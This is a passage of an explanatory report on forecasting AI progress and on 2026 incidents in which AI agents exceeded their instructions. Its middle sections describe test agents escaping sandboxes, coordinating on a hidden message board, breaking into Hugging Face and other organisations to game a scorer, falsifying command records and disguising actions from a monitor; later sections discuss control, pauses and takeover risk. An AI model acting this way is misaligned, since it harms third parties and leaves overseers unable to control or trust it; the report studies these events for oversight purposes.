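Pachocki lists four weaknesses in the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not capture improvements outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text.

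The last weakness makes it hard to judge how big the next step is. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error above the floor. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes only about 17 per cent. Pachocki expects progress near the floor to look slower on the chart while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability.

Outsiders thought the omission of later training was more serious than his list suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that OpenAI's chart showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A supervisor who tracked only the loss would have missed almost all of that progress.

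Part of that flat stretch could also come from OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total error on a file is 900 units and the old tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, the loss rises to 1.00 per token, even though the model predicts the file equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the sample of held-out text was small.

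Microsoft showed that two companies can compare figures when they use the same text and tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. He suggested that companies might instead report error per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer, and said they would need common test data.

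As thezvi also argues, low loss and mathematical ability could arrive together without one causing the other, because nearly everything about AI models has been improving at once. The experiments with equal loss and fixed data are some evidence that the link is real. But OpenAI's chart covers years in which the company changed both its training methods and its pretraining, so the chart cannot separate their effects.

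### Extending the trend in tests

Other forecasters extend the trend in what models can do, without using the loss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about a 61-fold increase over a period in which OpenAI's loss barely changed.

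The forecast depends heavily on which period it extrapolates from. In METR's table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the faster rate implies a horizon of about 15 hours by February 2026, and the slower rate just under 7. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours, so the faster rate came closer. METR's correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the gap between the two forecasts.

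METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To measure longer time horizons, someone must write tasks that take a skilled person several days and find out how long people take to complete them. Until then, nobody can tell from this measure whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down.

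The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which is less likely than a single benchmark to run out of hard questions all at once. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the best score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. The estimated rate predicted general progress well, but it does not predict any particular ability.

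People who forecast benchmark results have mostly guessed too low in recent years, as the competitive forecasters did with MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the panel in Hong's laboratory trial guessed too high, so adding a fixed amount to every expert forecast would not correct the errors.

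### The Riemann hypothesis

A striking recent failure of foresight concerns the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture ever since he proposed it.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* cautioned that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had developed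 the proof with Claude.

Specialists had not expected either result. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had never thought he would see the weaker statement proved in his lifetime and found the full proof far more shocking. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

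The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs, some of which have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

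IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided in early December whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody fully understands the proof yet, and Alpöge himself has said that he has not mastered all of the mathematics in it.

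A long proof is like the ten-step break-in described earlier, because partial success leaves the problem unsolved. In August, Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that fact gave little idea of how close it was to doing so. The partial results of August and October gave some warning, but they were equally consistent with another ten years of partial results. Someone extrapolating general trends would have predicted better mathematics, but not a proof of this particular theorem. No one can place the proof on OpenAI's scale either, because Anthropic has not published comparable loss figures.

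One surprise does not show that the experts' probabilities were wrong, since events with a 5 per cent chance happen one time in twenty. A fair test would count the famous problems that models have tried and failed to solve, and companies have less reason to announce those failures. But Keating and Conrey seem to have given the result much less than a 5 per cent chance.

The proof was also the joint work of a person and a model. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks in which Alpöge steered Claude towards promising approaches and Claude developed the arguments, increasingly ahead of him. A company cannot give every new model six weeks with an expert in every subject before release, so its tests will miss some abilities that depend on a skilled partner and a lot of time.

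Mathematicians could still check a result they had neither predicted nor understood, because the Riemann hypothesis is stated exactly and a program can verify each step of a proof.

### The five targets of prediction

The five targets from the start of the report differ greatly in how well forecasters can now hit them:

| Target | Evidence from recent work | How well forecasters meet it |
|---|---|---|
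| Pretraining loss | Well-tuned small models predicted the loss of models about ten times as large | Well, for one developer's data and methods. Long extrapolations depend on an unknown floor |
| Average benchmark score | Epoch's index rose about as fast in the year to September 2026 as its earlier trend implied | Fairly well over about a year. Only 18 of 46 individual tests followed a simple curve |
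| A particular ability | OpenAI matched abilities to losses only afterwards. Howe forecast induction during training | Poorly before training. Well during training for one simple ability in tiny models |
| When an ability will arrive | METR's faster trend was roughly right over six months. The Riemann proof surprised specialists | Roughly for general progress over months. Poorly for a specific achievement |
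| What a system will do in a particular situation | Neither loss nor test scores determine it | Poorly, except where restrictions reliably rule an action out |

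## Agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

Restrictions make an AI system's behavior predictable only if the system stays within them. In 2026, agents from several companies got past restrictions that should have kept them out of other people's computers. Most of the known cases happened while developers or government testers were training agents or measuring how well the agents could hack. Unlike the spies and thieves who misused Claude, the people who set these agents' goals had not asked them to attack anyone.

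### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known weakness and requires it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared internal server.

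Trouble with that server had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June security staff found similar behavior in an ExploitGym run after an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July, before the managers in charge of the response understood what the agents had been using the server for.

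Agents had a new message board within about a day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 6 per cent of them were on the board. Agents on the board usually went along with the others. Of 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

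On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Agents broke into Hugging Face the next day, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of its network. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

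At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alert about this on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two break-ins.

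OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the attack nine days after the break-in, and about eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen the message board. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, describes the company's account differently, saying OpenAI claimed to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both versions, Hugging Face detected the attack first. OpenAI could stop the tests quickly once it knew, but it was slow to notice the problem, as in Wiener's comparison with ataxia.

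### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they no longer needed to steal any. But they had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Much of the activity on the board was then aimed at fooling that check. Early accounts had said the agents were stealing answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test.

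OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, though hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around one. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. But it also acknowledges that many agents carried on for days after finding the right flag, which fits the investigators' explanation better.

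The agents most involved had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more computing time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but continued because it might help reach the goal. Another stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. This resembles a prompt injection, except that the message came from another agent. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings,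 which may explain why they followed such messages. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

Some of the cooperation is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent acted as an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Together, the agents reached several intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, though they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

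In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent also tried to falsify its own record by making it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But overseers read the same record as the scorer, so the same method could deceive them too.

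The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had attached an innocent-looking description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

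OpenAI also limited the scope of the inquiry, excluding how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The company could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they feared discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

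### Cases at other companies and in government tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company had found a fourth case in September.

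The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with products from both companies. CNA reported in August, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had acted without authorisation during the institute's tests of their abilities. The institute counted 19 such actions. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, they took place on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 14 per cent if the runs were independent. The figure is useful because it takes into account the runs in which nothing went wrong. However, testers had told these agents to hack something, so it doesn't show how often an agent answering a company's email would act without authorisation.

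NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found its agents had hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the Canadian company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing from inside a restricted test.

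California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The state's examples involve the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that agents allegedly entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

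The total number of such cases is unknown. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. A count that large probably includes many trivial events.

| Case | Who set the goal | Did anyone intend harm? | Safeguards off or misconfigured | Who noticed, and when | How it ended, or what followed |
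|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's testers, though agents later took orders from each other | No | Filters against hacking off on purpose; nobody monitoring the agents' reasoning; a shared server offered a way out | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI on 19 and 20 July | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest; OpenAI shut down the tests |
| Anthropic's first three cases, from April | People running hacking tests | No sign of it | Testers had misconfigured the tests | Anthropic, which disclosed them on 30 July | Anthropic halted some tests and training for several weeks |
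| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | The institute's testers | No | Agents could reach the live internet | The institute | The institute published an incident report |
| Meta, summer | Meta's testers | No sign of it | The test environment did not contain the agent | Meta | Meta disclosed the case |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | OpenAI's researchers | No sign of it | Limits on internet access failed; no automatic stop | OpenAI, allegedly within minutes | Staff allegedly intervened about two hours later |

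### Security failure or a tendency in the agents

OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goal. If that is right, the incidents were mostly ordinary security failures in artificial tests. Several facts support this interpretation. The testers had asked for hacking and had switched off the filters that block it, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most agents its staff used for coding, but not that of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

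OpenAI also repeated the test using the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. The agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is an impressive reduction, but the number of agents running also matters. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would have misbehaved before, a hundredfold reduction leaves 10, and it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials.

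The agents did not show any hostility to Hugging Face either. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the absence of malice does not show that the agents were safe, since Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without any malice.

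Critics are more worried because they see agents pursuing goals past limits the agents had recognised, in ways their designers did not foresee. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", though it describes the attack as an outlier.

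Evidence from before the hacking test best supports the view that its impossible tasks brought out an existing tendency in the agents and did not create it. The agent that left the first note in May needed a file about proteins, and one that had tried to get onto the internet four days earlier was filling in a spreadsheet. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator powers on the machine and used them to change the time. Training then rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the sharing of data with other agents through unauthorised channels both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

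Such behavior also occurred outside tests and training. According to the newsletter post *What Happened*, OpenAI paused internal access to another model after milder cases in which the model got around internal controls and one in which it disguised its actions from a monitor. OpenAI reported this the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Both explanations can be true, since poor security explains how the agents got out and training explains why they tried. If poor security was the only problem, repairing it should end the incidents, but if training also taught agents to look for ways around obstacles, each repair will hold only until an agent finds the next gap. OpenAI's rebuilt server lasted about a day in July, and the September case came after a much larger effort to strengthen its defences. The September case is some evidence that security repairs are not enough,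 although it was a single small escape that staff noticed within minutes and does not prove that the effort failed.

In its lawsuit, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of event, though not its details. By the end of May, it had enough evidence to expect that agents with impossible tasks would look for internet access and for each other. It could not have known that 700 of them would attack this particular company to learn about a check that did not exist. The general forecast was what mattered for control, because it was reason enough to monitor the tests and to stop them in June.

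### Pauses, a shelved model and outside inspectors

OpenAI shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, except for one version that it overlooked until 29 July. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. Axios reported that the pause in this stage of training, which rewards successful behavior, lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days later. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

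OpenAI now also requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in any training or test where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff must pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The episode of 20 September was an early test of these changes. An agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and used an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that California alleges OpenAI detected this within minutes, but had no automatic way of stopping the run, which continued for another two hours until reviewers intervened. If that is true, OpenAI detected the problem much faster than in July, when it needed days, but was still slow to act. Two hours is four times the new limit, if the alert was serious enough for the limit to apply, and about a sixth of the time the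 July agents took to spread through Hugging Face's network.

By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the 20 September episode, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed United States government websites during the summer. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

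These decisions are evidence that developers can still stop their own systems and will sometimes give up a release to do so. The shelving also shows that tests can reveal a model's tendency to exceed its instructions before customers encounter it. But withholding a model prevents only the harm that would follow from its release. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack, yet the attack still reached another company.

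By mid-November, the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, and Inc. Russia noted reports of a delay, which OpenAI had not linked to the incidents. Meanwhile, OpenAI had opened GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to customers in the Daybreak Red programme after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Delaying one model while releasing the other would be consistent if OpenAI trusted vetted customers with a powerful hacking tool but did not trust GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its instructions.

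OpenAI also agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its internal systems: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring tools. Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding what they do, but only in models and training periods OpenAI has agreed to beforehand. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Under those terms, Apollo would have seen the warning signs of May and June only if OpenAI had already chosen to include that research model.

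## The dispute among experts in late 2026

Developers had responded to the year's incidents with pauses, a shelved model and outside inspectors, but experts disagreed about whether this was enough, or even necessary. Some argued that nobody should build systems far more capable than people. Others wanted companies to slow down until they could supervise what they were building. A third group thought engineers, courts and regulators could deal with AI much as they do with other dangerous technologies.

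### The case against building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards what a system does, so they argue that it doesn't settle what the system will want once it has options it never had in training. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a system far more capable than people to end up with wants just as far from what its makers intended. They argue that it could satisfy most of those wants better by taking the resources people live on, and that people would lose the struggle.

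Many researchers accept that this could happen but hope to learn how to prevent it by trial and error, as engineers did with boilers and aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can learn this way only if they survive their errors. Developers can test their methods on weak systems, but the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to win. Engineers face a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. Yampolskiy also concludes that nobody should build such systems, partly because of his impossibility arguments.

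Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops development everywhere. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 (listed in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops the technology. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's demand to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

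A ban worded this way is hard to apply because nobody can tell before training whether a system will fit the description. Legislators would have to forbid something measurable, such as large collections of chips. But if better algorithms triple what the same chips can achieve each year, developers who stay within a fixed limit on chips could achieve nine times as much after two years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to outlaw research into more efficient methods.

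### The case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not think control is impossible, but in September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

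Later evidence supported the first reason. METR assessed AI research at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Amodei saw little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Trying to solve alignment with them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he wants done in that time, including more careful operations, more testing and research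 into what happens inside the models.

In his November post for OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reached a similar conclusion. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough for companies to let AI speed up pretraining as much as it could. Suppose that capability and safety research are in step until AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research 30 per cent faster. Developers would then have to cut the new speed of capability research by 35 per cent to bring the two back into step.

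This argument does not require proof that control is impossible, but it does assume that safety research on present systems will still be useful for much stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. If they are right, slowing down only postpones the problem.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained why he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two reasons depend on the third, because if nobody can control a superintelligent system, a government that builds one first gains no power from it and nobody gets the benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects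 that Amodei asserts that developers can build it safely more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but not that the same kind of care will be enough for superintelligence.

### Slowing down voluntarily

Amodei wants laws that would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

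Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says that no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

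Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. This will hardly slow present development, because older models can go on helping in the meantime. It would matter more if each model could build the next one within days. A 14-day wait would limit development to at most about 26 generations a year if each model helped to build its successor, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. The rule sets a minimum time for each redesign, which partly determines how far Good's intelligence explosion gets in a year.

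OpenAI's commitments have been more closely tied to its incidents. The pause after the 20 September escape lasted until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company now requires frontier models to be trained in environments cut off from the internet. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had shelved.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's first essay with the words "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state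 newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and keep an American monopoly.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs an exceptional response. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a technology's effects depend on how people adopt it, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They also argue that capability doesn't give a model power. A model may be very good at planning, but it gains power only when people connect it to something important, and they can require it to perform reliably on less important work first.

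If so, the people who use AI still make the important decisions and can protect themselves with familiar means such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safeguards inside a model are a poor main defence against misuse, because the model usually lacks the context. A model that helps write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. They would put more of the defences where the email arrives.

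They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI system increased donations to charity by three times as much as professional fundraisers did. This result counts against the prediction, although participants gave away only a few pence of a bonus and the effect did not last.

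In 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Airliners became safe because engineers improved them over decades. LeCun also thought at the time that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, which implies that there is plenty of time to make AI safe in the same way. A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis makes that claim harder to defend, although LeCun's doubts have mostly concerned how well language models understand the physical world.

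Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, relies more on the law. Tom's Hardware reports his view that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for damage. But he calls the present fears a distraction and does not think they justify regulation. Amodei agrees that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but says liability alone is not enough. A company can pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover, and the botnet that Amodei fears could cost more than most companies are worth.

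Others who see the problem as practical still want much better testing. At a Harvard discussion reported in *Who’s in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, called evaluating AI "not an unsolvable problem" and pointed to decades of research on how people use computers. He warned against letting a fixed group of, say, 20 organisations do all the evaluating, because members of the public might notice things the experts miss. His objection applies to Amodei's embedded evaluators if they replace public scrutiny, but the two could work side by side.

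### Two warnings in November

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X on 22 November, shortly after the release of the Riemann proof. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his argument at length. Wang called the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem ever devised. He argued that AI research is much less demanding, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it. He concluded that the remaining gaps are practical knowledge, "plumbing" and experiments.

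The inference is weaker than Wang suggests. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can try many arguments and keep the ones that work. AI researchers often have to choose between slow, expensive experiments, with no automatic way to check whether they chose well. Pachocki, who also expects sudden progress in AI research, acknowledges that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Wang listed experiments among the gaps, but that gap may be large.

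Wang doubted that people could keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without limit, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares have similar doubts, but Wang did not call for a ban. He criticized as "lazy thinking" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely, and he wanted the whole industry to leave its default path. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months. He also repeated a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of to self-improving AI. Wang's position is closest to Amodei's, although Wang offered no rule for how fast development should go.

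Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences, gave a more specific warning that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers will produce systems much better than people at almost everything. Patel, the interviewer, put Christiano's estimate at one in three for a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, an estimate that is not limited to one year.

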